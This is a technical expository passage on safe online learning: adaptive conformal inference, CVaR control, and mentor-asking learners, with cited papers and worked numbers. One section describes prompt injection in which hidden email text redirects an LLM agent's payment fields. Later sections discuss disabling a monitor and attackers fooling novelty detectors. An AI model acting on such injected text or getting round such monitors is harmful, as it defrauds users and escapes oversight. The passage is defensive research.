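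Setting α to exactly 0 doesn't prevent failures either. With a target of zero, a hit leaves α(t) unchanged and a miss lowers it by γ. If a learner starts at 0.1 with γ = 0.005, 20 misses bring α(t) to 0, where the set still ends at the largest past score. A 21st miss takes α(t) below 0, and every later answer is the full set. A larger step allows fewer misses, and with γ = 0.2 the first miss makes every later answer the full set. Only a starting level below 0 prevents that first miss, and a learner that starts there always answers with the full set.

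### Who chooses where the errors fall

As in the earlier case with a 10% target, an adversary can wait and then use up the permitted errors in one run. With γ = 0.0005 and α = 0.001, ACI may make no errors in a million rounds, and it can make at most 3 more than the 1,000 its target allows. For 999,000 rounds the adversary sends outcomes that match the forecast, and α(t) climbs to about 0.5. In the last 1,000 rounds it sends outcomes just outside each set, and the learner misses every time. The final error rate is exactly 0.1%, so the learner has still hit its target. With γ = 0.005 the longest such run is about 200 misses, and the adversary can repeat it every 200,000 rounds.

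Errors can also concentrate on the most valuable items. A fraud filter might check a million payments, of which 1,000 are for a million dollars each and the rest for 50 dollars. The bank loses $50,000 if all 1,000 permitted errors fall on ordinary payments, and a billion dollars if they fall on the large ones. ACI records only hits and misses, so it treats both cases alike. A fraudster who can follow α(t) can easily cause the second case. He sends a large payment whenever the filter isn't giving its fallback answer, and harmless small ones in between. By then, these openings come about once every thousand rounds.

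The operator could feed dollar losses into the rule instead of misses, but the guarantee then scales with the largest possible loss, as it does for Hedge. A bound of a few errors becomes a bound of a few million dollars, which is still better than a billion. This helps a bank, because money losses can be added up, but it doesn't help when the largest possible loss has no known limit.

### Rare actions inside a large average

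Even without a clever adversary, an overall rate can hide the failures of one rare kind of action, as it hid the failures among the hospital's children. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this in language-model agents, which are programs that act by issuing structured commands called tool calls. A payment call, for instance, has one field for the amount and another for the account. Untrusted text, such as an incoming email, may legitimately influence the wording of a reply but should never set an account number. An attacker can hide instructions in such text to redirect a payment. The paper counts a violation when untrusted text changes a field against the user's intent and the controller lets the change through.

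Let p be the share of all fields that have a particular role, such as naming the destination of a payment or message. If a controller keeps the violation rate over all fields at or below α, the rate within that role can still be as high as α/p, because every violation may fall there. In the tests, destination fields made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% overall limit allows violations in about 8% of them. The possible rate is higher for rarer roles, and once p is no larger than α, the overall limit allows violations in every field with that role.

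A controller that receives only overall losses cannot detect which role the violations are in. Rahman and colleagues construct two situations with the same scores and overall losses, but all violations are in message text in one and in account numbers in the other. The controller must therefore behave the same way in both. To guarantee a violation rate of at most 1% for a role with a 12% share, it has to hold the overall rate to 0.12%, so it blocks more legitimate actions even when nobody is attacking the accounts.

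On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents, a controller with a limit of 10% on its overall violation rate had a rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked destination field.

The remedy is to give each role its own threshold and limit. With a 1% limit on destination fields, this method had violation rates of 0.0% to 0.3% across six language models, whereas methods with a single threshold had rates as high as 21.2%. It also blocked more useful work, scoring 9.4% to 14.9% on the paper's utility measure, while some methods that broke the limit scored above 40%. These figures come from a diagnostic score that is partly based on the attacker's own text, so they don't predict how a deployed detector would perform.

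Separate limits require enough examples of each role, because the smallest limit the method can certify for a role with n examples is 1/(n + 1). Credential fields, such as passwords, had between 0 and 22 calibration examples per split of the data, and their smallest certifiable limit averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. With so few examples, the method has to pool credentials with other high-risk fields, which brings back some of the dilution. Its guarantee also assumes that calibration and deployment data are exchangeable, so an attacker who changes tactics can invalidate it.

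### Averaging only the worst rounds

An average can also be low despite a few terrible rounds, if most rounds are good. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at tail level τ averages the loss over only the worst 1 − τ of rounds. Suppose one system has a loss of 0.05 on every round, and another has a loss of 1 on 5% of rounds and 0 on the rest. Both have an average loss of 0.05, but at τ = 0.99 the first has a CVaR of 0.05 and the second has a CVaR of 1.

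Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, give an online method that keeps CVaR near a target on every sequence. The difficulty is that CVaR is not a sum over rounds. Whether today's loss belongs to the worst 1% depends on losses that haven't happened yet, so the learner cannot simply add it up as ACI adds up misses. A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 solves this:

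CVaR = min over c of [ c + Σ_t max(R_t − c, 0) / ((1 − τ)T) ],

where R_t is the loss in round t and c is a threshold that separates ordinary losses from tail losses.

For example, suppose ten rounds have eight losses of 0.1, one of 0.5 and one of 0.9, and τ = 0.8. The worst two rounds average 0.7. With c = 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.4/(0.2 × 10) = 0.7. With c = 0 it gives 1.1 and with c = 0.9 it gives 0.9, so a poor threshold can overstate the risk but never understate it. Once the threshold is fixed, each round has its own term, c + max(R_t − c, 0)/(1 − τ), and the learner can add up these terms.

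The method adjusts two numbers. One is λ, which sets how boldly the system acts, and the other is the threshold c. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system acts with its current λ and observes the loss.
2. It computes the charge for the round from the loss and the current c.
3. It lowers λ by γ(charge − α), where α is the target for CVaR, so a charge below the target raises λ.
4. It sets c to the value that would have made the total charge so far smallest, with a penalty for straying from the middle of the range. The penalty keeps c from jumping about.

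The experiments use τ = 0.85, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. With these values, if c is 0.2 and a round has a loss of 0.5, the charge is 0.2 + 0.3/0.15 = 2.2, and λ falls by 0.105. If c later drops to 0.05, each round without loss has a charge of 0.05 and raises λ by 0.0025, so 42 such rounds undo the fall.

The theorem limits CVaR after T rounds to the target plus a term that shrinks like 1/√T. Its proof first bounds the average charge. If λ ends at 0 or above, adding up the updates shows that the total charge is at most αT + λ(1)/γ. If λ ends below 0, the proof uses the same bound up to the last round in which λ was at least 0. All later losses are zero, because the theorem assumes that the loss is at its minimum whenever λ is below its range, and rounds without loss cannot raise CVaR. The proof then shows that the average charge is not far below the true CVaR. A changing c could in principle give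 a lower average charge than every fixed c, and the charges would then understate the risk. Chen and colleagues limit this gap by bounding the regret of the threshold from below as well as from above.

The guarantee holds even if the adversary sees λ before choosing the loss, so it does not rely on hidden randomness. It requires the safe setting, which has the same role as the full prediction set in ACI.

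### Toxic text and stock portfolios

In the first experiment, a small language model, Llama 3.2-3B, wrote several responses to each prompt. Another model scored their toxicity, and a filter rejected those scoring above λ. If it rejected them all, the user saw nothing and the loss was zero. Otherwise the loss was the highest toxicity among the accepted responses, as scored by a second model standing in for human judges. Chen and colleagues ran the filter on a stable stream, one that grew steadily more toxic, and one with sudden jumps. With a target of 0.1 and τ between 0.75 and 0.9, CVaR settled near the target in all three. A fixed filter tuned on the first 1,000 samples was much stricter than it needed to be.

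The second experiment split money between the S&P 500 share index and an index of ten-year US Treasury bonds, with λ as the share in stocks. The target was an average loss of 1% over the worst 15% of days. From 1991 to 2025, CVaR over a moving window of 180 days stayed close to the target, with modest rises around the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the market turbulence after 2020. The controller sold stocks in the crises and bought them back as markets recovered. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because it assumes the smallest possible loss when λ falls below 0. The portfolio then holds only bonds, which can still lose money.

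Both results show that the method adapts well, but they concern tails that are 10% to 25% of rounds. In a 180-day window, the worst 15% is 27 days. One day with a 10% loss fits within the target if losses on the other 26 days average about 0.65%. The toxic streams followed a schedule that the experimenters set, so no opponent reacted to the filter. Chen and colleagues also discarded the first 100 rounds of every run, which is reasonable for judging long-run behaviour but leaves out the period when the controller has the least data.

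### Narrowing the tail to one round

Raising τ narrows the tail, but a bound on CVaR can still allow many catastrophes. With τ = 0.99 and a million rounds, CVaR is the average loss over the worst 10,000 rounds. A target of 0.1 then allows 1,000 rounds with the maximum loss of 1 if the other 9,000 in the tail lose nothing, which is as many as an error rate of 0.001 allows. In general, if every round either fails completely or loses nothing, keeping CVaR at or below α is the same as keeping the failure rate at or below α(1 − τ), for any α below 1. CVaR is therefore more informative than an average only when losses can fall between 0 and 1.

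The theorem also stops giving a useful bound well before the tail shrinks to one round. The table shows the proved slack, the amount by which CVaR may exceed its target, for losses between 0 and 1. It assumes a target of 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and a starting λ of 0.5.

| τ | Rounds T | Rounds in the tail | Proved slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2.6 |
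| 0.99 | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.08 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1 | 260,000 |

An average of losses between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, so the bound in the second row guarantees nothing, and the one in the last row is hundreds of thousands of times larger than that maximum. The slack grows roughly like 1/(1 − τ)² because each tail loss enters the charge with a weight of 1/(1 − τ), and the proof multiplies by that weight twice. At τ = 0.99, reducing the slack to the target of 0.1 takes more than 650 million rounds.

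A sharper proof could improve the middle rows but not the last one. When the tail is a single round, CVaR is the largest loss in the sequence. An adversary that sees λ can wait for any round in which the system is not at its safe setting and impose a loss of 1, which makes the largest loss 1 whatever the algorithm does afterwards. As with ACI, only a system that never leaves its safe setting is protected from this.

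### When an average is enough

Averages are the right measure when no small group of decisions matters much. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, call such a setting low-stakes. More exactly, a setting is low-stakes if people care only about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system may do badly for a while on a new kind of input, but it learns from the results, and the bad period has little effect on the long-run average.

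To state the condition quantitatively, let B be the most that one decision can change the total value, counting all its later consequences and assuming every later decision is good. Let k be the number of rounds between a decision and the first later decision that benefits from its feedback. The goal is to fall short of a well-behaved system by at most about Bk√T over T rounds, which has the same form as a regret bound.

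If each round is worth at most 1 unit, the total at stake is T, so the bound is informative only when Bk is well below √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. A spam filter that updates every ten messages and can lose 1 unit on each has Bk = 10, so its shortfall is at most about 10,000 units, or 1% of the total. If one wrong decision can lose 1,000 units, the bound is 10 million units, ten times the total at stake.

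Because B includes later consequences, a decision can cause a large loss even when its immediate effect is tiny. Switching off a monitor causes no loss in that round but can spoil the feedback for all later rounds.

The condition depends on the learner's situation, not the learning algorithm, so an operator can sometimes bring it about. For example, a bank can reduce the harm any single decision can cause by limiting automatic payments to $100 and holding each one for a day. Shortening the delay between decisions and feedback helps in the same proportion as reducing losses.

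A system can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. Safeguards may force every large change to take thousands of small steps, but those steps can still add up to a disaster if nobody understands their combined effect. Feedback corrects only what the loss measures, so a low average loss is reassuring only if the loss measures the right thing.

### Sequences that end at the first failure

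Some failures end the sequence. A drone that crashes makes no further flights, so the usual argument that early errors fade as T grows doesn't apply. Suppose the run ends at its first error, in round S. The error rate is then 1/S, and ACI's guarantee holds for every S, including 1. Its limit on the number of errors is αT + α(1)/γ + 1, which is at least 1 whenever the starting level α(1) is 0 or above, so the guarantee can't rule out a first error for any choice of target or step size.

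Dividing errors by the planned horizon can make the outcome look better than it is. If a drone was due to make a million flights and crashes on the tenth, one error divided by a million is a rate of 0.0001%, a thousandth of a 0.1% target. But this calculation counts the 999,990 flights that never took place as successes.

The important quantity for a single drone is its chance of completing every flight, which is the product of its chances of completing each one. Plaut and colleagues use this kind of product to score a learner. If each flight independently has a 0.1% chance of failure, the drone has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 flights and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. To have a 99% chance of surviving a million flights, it needs a failure chance of about one in 100 million per flight.

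The owner of 1,000 such drones, by contrast, can budget accurately using the failure rate of 0.1% per flight. After 1,000 flights each, about 370 drones are still flying. The average is useful here because each crash destroys only one drone. It would not be useful if one failure could ground the whole fleet, or if there were only one drone.

The low-stakes condition leads to the same conclusion. A failure that ends the run loses the value of every later round. If each round is worth 1 unit, an early failure loses almost T units, so B is about T. The permitted shortfall of Bk√T is then at least about T√T. For a million rounds, that is a billion units, a thousand times the value of the whole run.

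## Bounding the chance of any catastrophe by asking for help

Survival requires success in every round, so a drone's owner needs a bound on the total chance of a crash, which neither an error rate nor a CVaR target supplies. Plaut and colleagues prove such a bound for a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. In their model, the payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability that answer y_t to input x_t avoids catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all T rounds, and this holds even if the rounds are not independent. If π(x) is the mentor's answer to input x, the learner's regret is

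R_T = Π_t μ_t(x_t, π(x_t)) − Π_t μ_t(x_t, y_t).

A mentor with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout and a learner with a 98.9% chance give a regret of 0.01.

### Total regret must go to zero

Plaut and colleagues require what they call subconstant regret, meaning that expected total regret, not only the average per round, goes to zero as the horizon T grows. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe. Learner A takes a risk of 1/√T in each round, so its average regret vanishes. Learner B takes a risk of T^(−4/3) in each round, so its total risk is about T^(−1/3).

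| Horizon T | A's risk per round | A's chance of no catastrophe | B's risk per round | B's chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.003% | 0.002 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 10^(−44) | 0.000005 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | about 10^(−435) | 0.00000001 | 99% |

A keeps improving by the usual standard while its chance of survival approaches zero. B's total risk rises with every round, but the total over a whole run is lower for longer runs because B knows T in advance and takes far less risk per round.

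The learner never sees its payoffs. After a safe flight, for example, nobody knows whether the chance of a crash was one in ten or one in a billion. The learner gets information only from the mentor's answers. Each question burdens the mentor, so Plaut and colleagues also require the share of rounds with a question to go to zero.

### Why a few questions are not enough

The learner needs some reason to think that the mentor's answer to one input is safe for a similar one. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that if the learner answers input x with the mentor's answer to another input x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's on x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. For a drone landing in a crosswind, L might be 0.001 per km/h. If the drone lands in a 32 km/h wind using the mentor's approach for a 30 km/h wind, its risk of catastrophe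 is then at most 0.2 percentage points higher than the mentor's.

This assumption alone does not suffice. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any learner whose share of questions goes to zero, some environment pushes its expected regret towards 1, although the mentor there is perfectly safe. The construction uses inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and two possible answers:

1. Divide the interval into f equal sections, and toss a coin for each to decide which answer is safe there.
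2. Give the safe answer a payoff of 1 throughout its section.
3. Give the other answer a payoff of 1 at the section's edges, falling steadily to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle.

Both answers are harmless at the edges of each section, so the safe answer can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. Asking for help in one section tells the learner nothing about the others.

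With L = 1, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, the proof uses about 31,600 sections, and the learner asks no questions in at least 30,600 of them. In those sections it can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time, and each wrong answer carries an average risk of about 8 in a million. These risks add up to 3.8, which leaves about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With 100 million rounds and 10,000 questions, that chance falls to about 4 in a million.

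The number of sections matters because a learner with more questions than sections could ask once in each. If there were as many sections as rounds, the payoffs would dip so little that even a learner that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of surviving. The theorem doesn't require an adversary and holds even if the learner knows L and every input beforehand.

The mentor's policy in this construction depends on more and more coin tosses as T grows, but limiting how complicated the policy can be is not enough without local generalization. Suppose the mentor follows a very simple policy, answering "yes" only on one short interval, and any departure from the mentor's answer is fatal. If the interval is one of 31,600 equal sections, a learner that asks 1,000 questions has at most a 3% chance of finding it. About 32 of the million inputs land there, so the learner is almost certain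 to make a fatal error.

### Hedge plus a question about anything unfamiliar

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class. It keeps a weight on each policy in the class, as Hedge does, and a store of past inputs with the mentor's answers. Each round goes as follows:

1. With probability p, the learner asks the mentor, follows the answer and reduces the weight of every policy that disagreed with it.
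2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights and looks at the answer that policy proposes.
3. It finds the nearest stored input to which the mentor gave that same answer. If this is more than a distance r away, the learner asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores the new input.
4. If the stored input is close enough, the learner gives the proposed answer.

Step 3 compares the input only with cases where the mentor gave the proposed answer, because even a close resemblance to a case where the mentor did something else is no reason to go ahead.

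Hedge limits the number of wrong proposals, meaning proposals that differ from the mentor's answer, and the distance test limits the harm each one can do. Suppose there are ten candidate policies, one of which is the mentor's, with inputs between 0 and 1, L = 1, a million rounds, p = 0.1 and r = 0.0001. The expected number of wrong proposals is at most 2 ln(10)/p², or about 461. With Hedge alone, the learner could still give up to an expected 461 wrong answers, any of which could be fatal. The distance test alone would limit the risk of each answer to 0.0001, but an adversary could make the learner take that risk in every round, and its chance of surviving all million rounds would then be about e^(−100). Using both limits the total risk to 461 × 0.0001, or about 0.046.

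The last step uses the fact that the chance of at least one bad event is at most the sum of the separate chances, so a bound on the sum also bounds the difference between the two products.

In this example, the learner asks about 100,000 questions at random. The distance test adds at most about 20,000. Stored inputs with the same answer are nearly all more than 0.0001 apart, so the interval has room for only about 10,000 per answer.

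### The theorem and its price

The general theorem replaces the ten policies with an infinite class, which must be learnable. The class must either have finite Littlestone dimension, in which case an adversary may choose the inputs, or have finite VC dimension, in which case the inputs must be σ-smooth. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of yes and no answers. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold rule answers "yes" to a smaller number and "no" to a larger one.

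The theorem also assumes local generalization, exact distances, and a mentor who has a fixed policy and answers every question before the learner has to act. It bounds regret for any mentor, but small regret makes catastrophe unlikely only if the mentor is almost always safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

For inputs with n dimensions (n numbers describing each case), regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table shows these rates for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column is based on one minute per question.

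| Dimensions | Regret | Questions | Mentor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,700 hours |
| 2 | 0.06 | 251,000 | 4,200 hours |
| 5 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 8,900 hours |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 12,000 hours |

In one dimension, the mentor works for about a year and the learner handles 90% of the rounds, for an added risk of 1%. In ten dimensions, the mentor answers 72% of the rounds, and the learner may still have a 52% chance of a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. A mentor who handled every round would remove that risk, so using the learner isn't worth it. Reducing the regret to 0.01 in ten dimensions would take 10^42 rounds.

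The cause is the number of stored inputs needed to make new ones familiar. Covering a unit interval at a spacing of 0.01 takes about 100 inputs, and covering a ten-dimensional unit cube at the same spacing takes about 10^20.

The ignored factors are large enough to matter. For a class with Littlestone dimension 1 and L = 1, the proof bounds the regret by 2T^(−1/(2n+1)) ln(eT). Over a million rounds, this bound is 0.30 in one dimension (n = 1) and 15 in ten dimensions, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. An operator can lower the bound by allowing more questions. In one dimension, setting p to 0.23 and r to 0.000018 reduces it to 0.01, with at most about 340,000 questions in total.

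Computation is another obstacle because the algorithm updates a weight for every policy in a finite set that stands in for the class. With d = 2 and a million rounds, the set used in the proof may contain nearly 2 trillion policies.

### A threshold that an adversary cannot exploit

For simple one-dimensional policies, Plaut and colleagues give a second algorithm that needs no list of policies. It divides the range of inputs into buckets of width 1/g, asks the mentor about the first input in each bucket, and repeats that answer for later inputs in the same bucket. Once a bucket has been in use for T/g rounds, the algorithm splits it in half. The half containing the input it asked about keeps the answer, and the algorithm asks again only if an input arrives in the other half.

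If the mentor's answer changes at most K − 1 times across the range, the regret is at most 2LKT/g². With inputs between 0 and 1, the number of questions is at most 5g. A threshold rule changes its answer once, so K = 2. With L = 1, a million rounds and g = 20,000, the regret is at most 0.01 and the number of questions is at most 100,000, including all constants.

This holds for every sequence of inputs, including the midpoint attack that makes a standard online learner err forever. The attack still produces wrong answers here, but they occur ever closer to the threshold, where local generalization makes either answer almost equally safe. The result therefore depends heavily on local generalization, and the bound does not apply if the danger jumps at the threshold, as it does at the edge of a cliff.

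### When an action changes what comes next

In the model so far, the learner and the mentor are scored on the same inputs, and only for safety. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds ordinary rewards and lets each action affect the next situation, with no resets. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which without help.

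Their regret compares the learner's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same situation and then follow their own paths. Ordinary regret would be zero for a learner in Hell, as it was for the earlier learner that ruined itself in round 1.

The proof has three steps, each of which works for a range of algorithms:

1. Take any learner that does well when it sees the right answer every round. Let it ask in a random fraction of rounds and learn only from those. If it asks k questions in T rounds, its regret bound grows by a factor of T/k.
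2. Add the distance test, which turns a limit on the number of errors into a limit on the total chance of catastrophe.
3. Show that a learner whose total shortfall in the safety model is at most R, for every allowed set of payoffs, has a reward regret of at most (T + 1)R.

The third step splits the shortfall in reward into two parts. One arises because the learner ends up in worse situations than the mentor would reach, and the other because it acts worse than the mentor would in the situations it does reach. The step bounds the first part by assuming that local generalization also holds for the probabilities of what happens next. Under this assumption, a learner that nearly always acts as the mentor would, and deviates only where the consequences are almost the same, meets nearly the same mix of situations as the mentor.

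The reward regret and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million rounds and one dimension, again ignoring constants and logarithms, each is about 32,000. A learner that fell into Hell in round 1 would lose almost a million units, so the bound allows about a 3% chance of that. In ten dimensions, both figures are about 534,000, so the bound allows a learner to lose more than half of the available reward.

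Plaut and colleagues describe the result as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded, high-stakes environment without resets. They also write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Both judgements seem fair, since the theorem shows that such learning is possible in principle. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the learner examples before it starts could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

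### Caution with a list of possible worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces the distance test with probabilities over models of the world. Its agent starts with a probability for each model in a possibly infinite list and updates these probabilities as it observes. It adds models to a set, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, then chooses the plan whose worst result under the models in that set is best.

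Suppose three world-models have probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%. A new treatment is worth 0.9 under the first and 0 under the others, while the standard treatment is worth 0.5 under all three. An agent that maximised expected value would choose the new treatment, which averages 0.81. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models. The new treatment's worst case is then 0, so the agent chooses the standard one. With β = 0.85, it keeps only the first model and chooses the new treatment.

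The agent asks the mentor when its estimate of what the mentor could achieve exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin. If the estimate is 0.9, the worst case is 0.5 and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, it asks with probability 20%. If its worst case is 0, it always asks, whatever the margin.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's plans eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's, while the probability of asking goes to zero. Their safety theorem shows that for any event in a chosen complexity class that has never happened, a high enough β ensures that the agent probably never causes it for the first time, even if the designers could not have described it. The bound of Plaut and colleagues also applies without a description of the failure, because it holds for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization. Cohen and Hutter don't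 assume local generalization, but they require the true world-model to be on the agent's list of models, and the calculation is intractable in general. Their value guarantee also measures performance from the agent's current position, so it doesn't count losses from earlier mistakes.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gets explicit rates by assuming finitely many hypotheses, situations and actions. A trap is a situation after which good long-run performance is impossible. The advisor, Kosoy's term for the mentor, must never enter a trap and must choose the best action with at least some small probability. At intervals the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers.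 Otherwise it delegates the decision to the advisor.

An advisor who chooses at random among safe actions would satisfy this condition, and the agent would still learn to act almost optimally. This is an advantage over the algorithms of Plaut and colleagues, which aim only to match the mentor. If the agent values the future over roughly a million rounds, the bound on its regret rate is about 0.03 of the maximum reward, and the number of delegations is of order 32, ignoring a factor that grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. For ten hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who picks the best action 10% of the time, that factor is at least 72, not counting an unspecified constant. The regret bound then exceeds 2, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1.

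### Saying "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh proposed "knows what it knows" learning in 2008. The learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", and it may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. Suppose one of N rules is perfect, and the learner answers only when all the surviving rules agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know", sees the right answer, and eliminates at least one rule. It never errs, and it says "I don't know" at most N − 1 times. With 1,000 rules, that means up to 999 admissions and no errors, compared with up to 9 errors for the halving algorithm described earlier. When one error can be fatal, the 999 admissions are preferable. The scheme fails if every rule on the list is wrong about the same input, because the learner then gives a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know". If the rules are thresholds on an interval, the midpoint attack makes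 the learner say "I don't know" forever.

Goel and colleagues (2023) reduce this problem with a model in which ordinary inputs come from a fixed random source and an adversary may inject any number of others. Abstaining on an injected input is not penalized, but abstaining on an ordinary one counts as an error. For a fixed threshold and uniform ordinary inputs, the learner can avoid all wrong answers by abstaining whenever the input falls in the interval where the threshold may still lie. An ordinary input falls in that interval only if it is closer to the threshold than every earlier ordinary input on its side, so the learner abstains on fewer than 28 of a million ordinary inputs on average. The adversary's midpoints cannot raise this average because they only narrow the interval.

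In both cases someone reveals the right answer after the learner abstains. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner without this help. In each round it either abstains, which gives a reward of 0 and no information, or commits to an existing policy, which gives a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The reward for committing changes with the input at a rate of at most L, and is positive at a central point that represents the policy's training conditions.

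Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary in this model. If the inputs come from a distribution where the average distance from the centre is infinite, there is a reward function for which any learner that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Many standard bandit algorithms do commit in the first round, because they start by trying every action once.

They also prove that caution is not always enough. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the centre, and the reward for committing is either 1 everywhere or 1 − LT everywhere, with equal probability. With L = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the possible rewards are 1 and −99. A learner that never commits forgoes 500 on average, and a learner that commits once loses 49.5 on average in that round alone. Both losses grow linearly with T. Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that commits only within a trusted region around the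 centre, and only where its evidence does not already show harm. Its average regret goes to zero if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the guarantee does not cover adversarially chosen inputs.

### Steps for a designer

1. List the actions that nobody can undo, including those that do harm only later, such as disabling a backup. Each of these needs a limit on its total probability. An average is enough for the rest, and it may be possible to move actions off the list by capping or delaying them.
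2. For each situation in which such an action is available, check that a true fallback answer exists. "Do nothing" is safe for a loan system and dangerous for a car in the fast lane. Asking the mentor is a fallback only if the answer arrives in time. If neither option is safe, the system must avoid getting into that situation, and none of these theorems shows how.
3. Choose the features that the novelty test compares, and keep them few, since each added dimension multiplies the number of questions. Then work backwards from the acceptable risk. With at most 461 wrong proposals, L = 1 and an acceptable added risk of 1%, the distance r must be at most 0.01/461, or about 0.00002. Someone has to justify the value of L from knowledge of the domain, because the learner never observes it.
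4. Budget the supervisor's time for the whole run. Questions about unfamiliar inputs come mostly at the start, when the store is empty, and random questions continue at a steady rate. Decide in advance what the system does when the supervisor is busy or the budget runs out.

The limit on questions matters because a learner that stops asking loses its protection. Plaut and colleagues show that a hard cap on questions can preserve the guarantee in the limit of long horizons, but at a realistic horizon the guarantee may be weak. If the learner expects to ask 100,000 questions in a million rounds, their argument sets the cap at about 316,000. It allows up to a 32% chance of reaching the cap and treats every run that reaches it as a possible catastrophe. Once the learner reaches the cap, switching to the fallback answer is safer than guessing.

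Random questions also help check the assumptions. Suppose the learner asks in a random 10% of rounds and records what it would otherwise have done. If 300 of those records differ from the mentor's answers, it has probably made about 3,000 wrong proposals overall. That is far more than the 461 the theorem allows, so the mentor's policy is probably not in the assumed class.

### Can an attacker fake familiarity?

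The distance test protects the learner only if dangerous differences show up as large distances. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps just above 3 mm, a test that compares sizes in millimetres will treat the two spots as nearly the same case. They answer that a better description of the cases would place them far apart, and that the learner needs only a way to measure how close a new case is to the stored ones, not the description itself.

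The theorem requires exact distances, which the paper compares to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and it describes building such a detector as a major open problem. In a real system the detector would often be a trained model, and an attacker could search for inputs that it wrongly accepts as familiar. Suppose a deployment includes 500 truly unfamiliar inputs, the detector has a 1% chance of accepting each one, and the learner has a 50% chance of giving a fatal answer to each accepted input. The learner would make 2.5 fatal errors on average and have only about an 8% chance of making none. If an attacker can try inputs repeatedly, a detection rate measured on ordinary data does not predict how many the detector will accept.

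Defences include limiting repeated attempts and using physical measurements that an attacker cannot easily alter. Neither restores the theorem's guarantee, so the designer should treat the detector's failure rate under attack as a separate part of the total risk.

### What if the mentor is wrong?

The bound is relative to the mentor, so the learner can inherit the mentor's risk. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error in each round has a 37% chance of surviving a million rounds, and a learner with a regret of 0.01 may have a 36% chance.

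The guarantee also depends on the mentor being consistent, because the proof assumes that one policy in the class matches every answer the mentor would give. If the best policy disagrees with the mentor in 1% of a million rounds, perhaps because the mentor is tired or several people share the job, the bound on wrong proposals rises by 10,000. With r = 0.0001 and L = 1, that adds 1 to the bound on total risk, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. In ten dimensions, the rates require 720,000 answers from the mentor, a workload likely to cause this kind of error.

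Cohen and Hutter warn against relying on a supervisor who watches and steps in, because the supervisor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never have taken those actions themselves. In the ask-for-help algorithms, the mentor chooses the action, so they only have to act safely and don't have to spot danger in the agent's plans.
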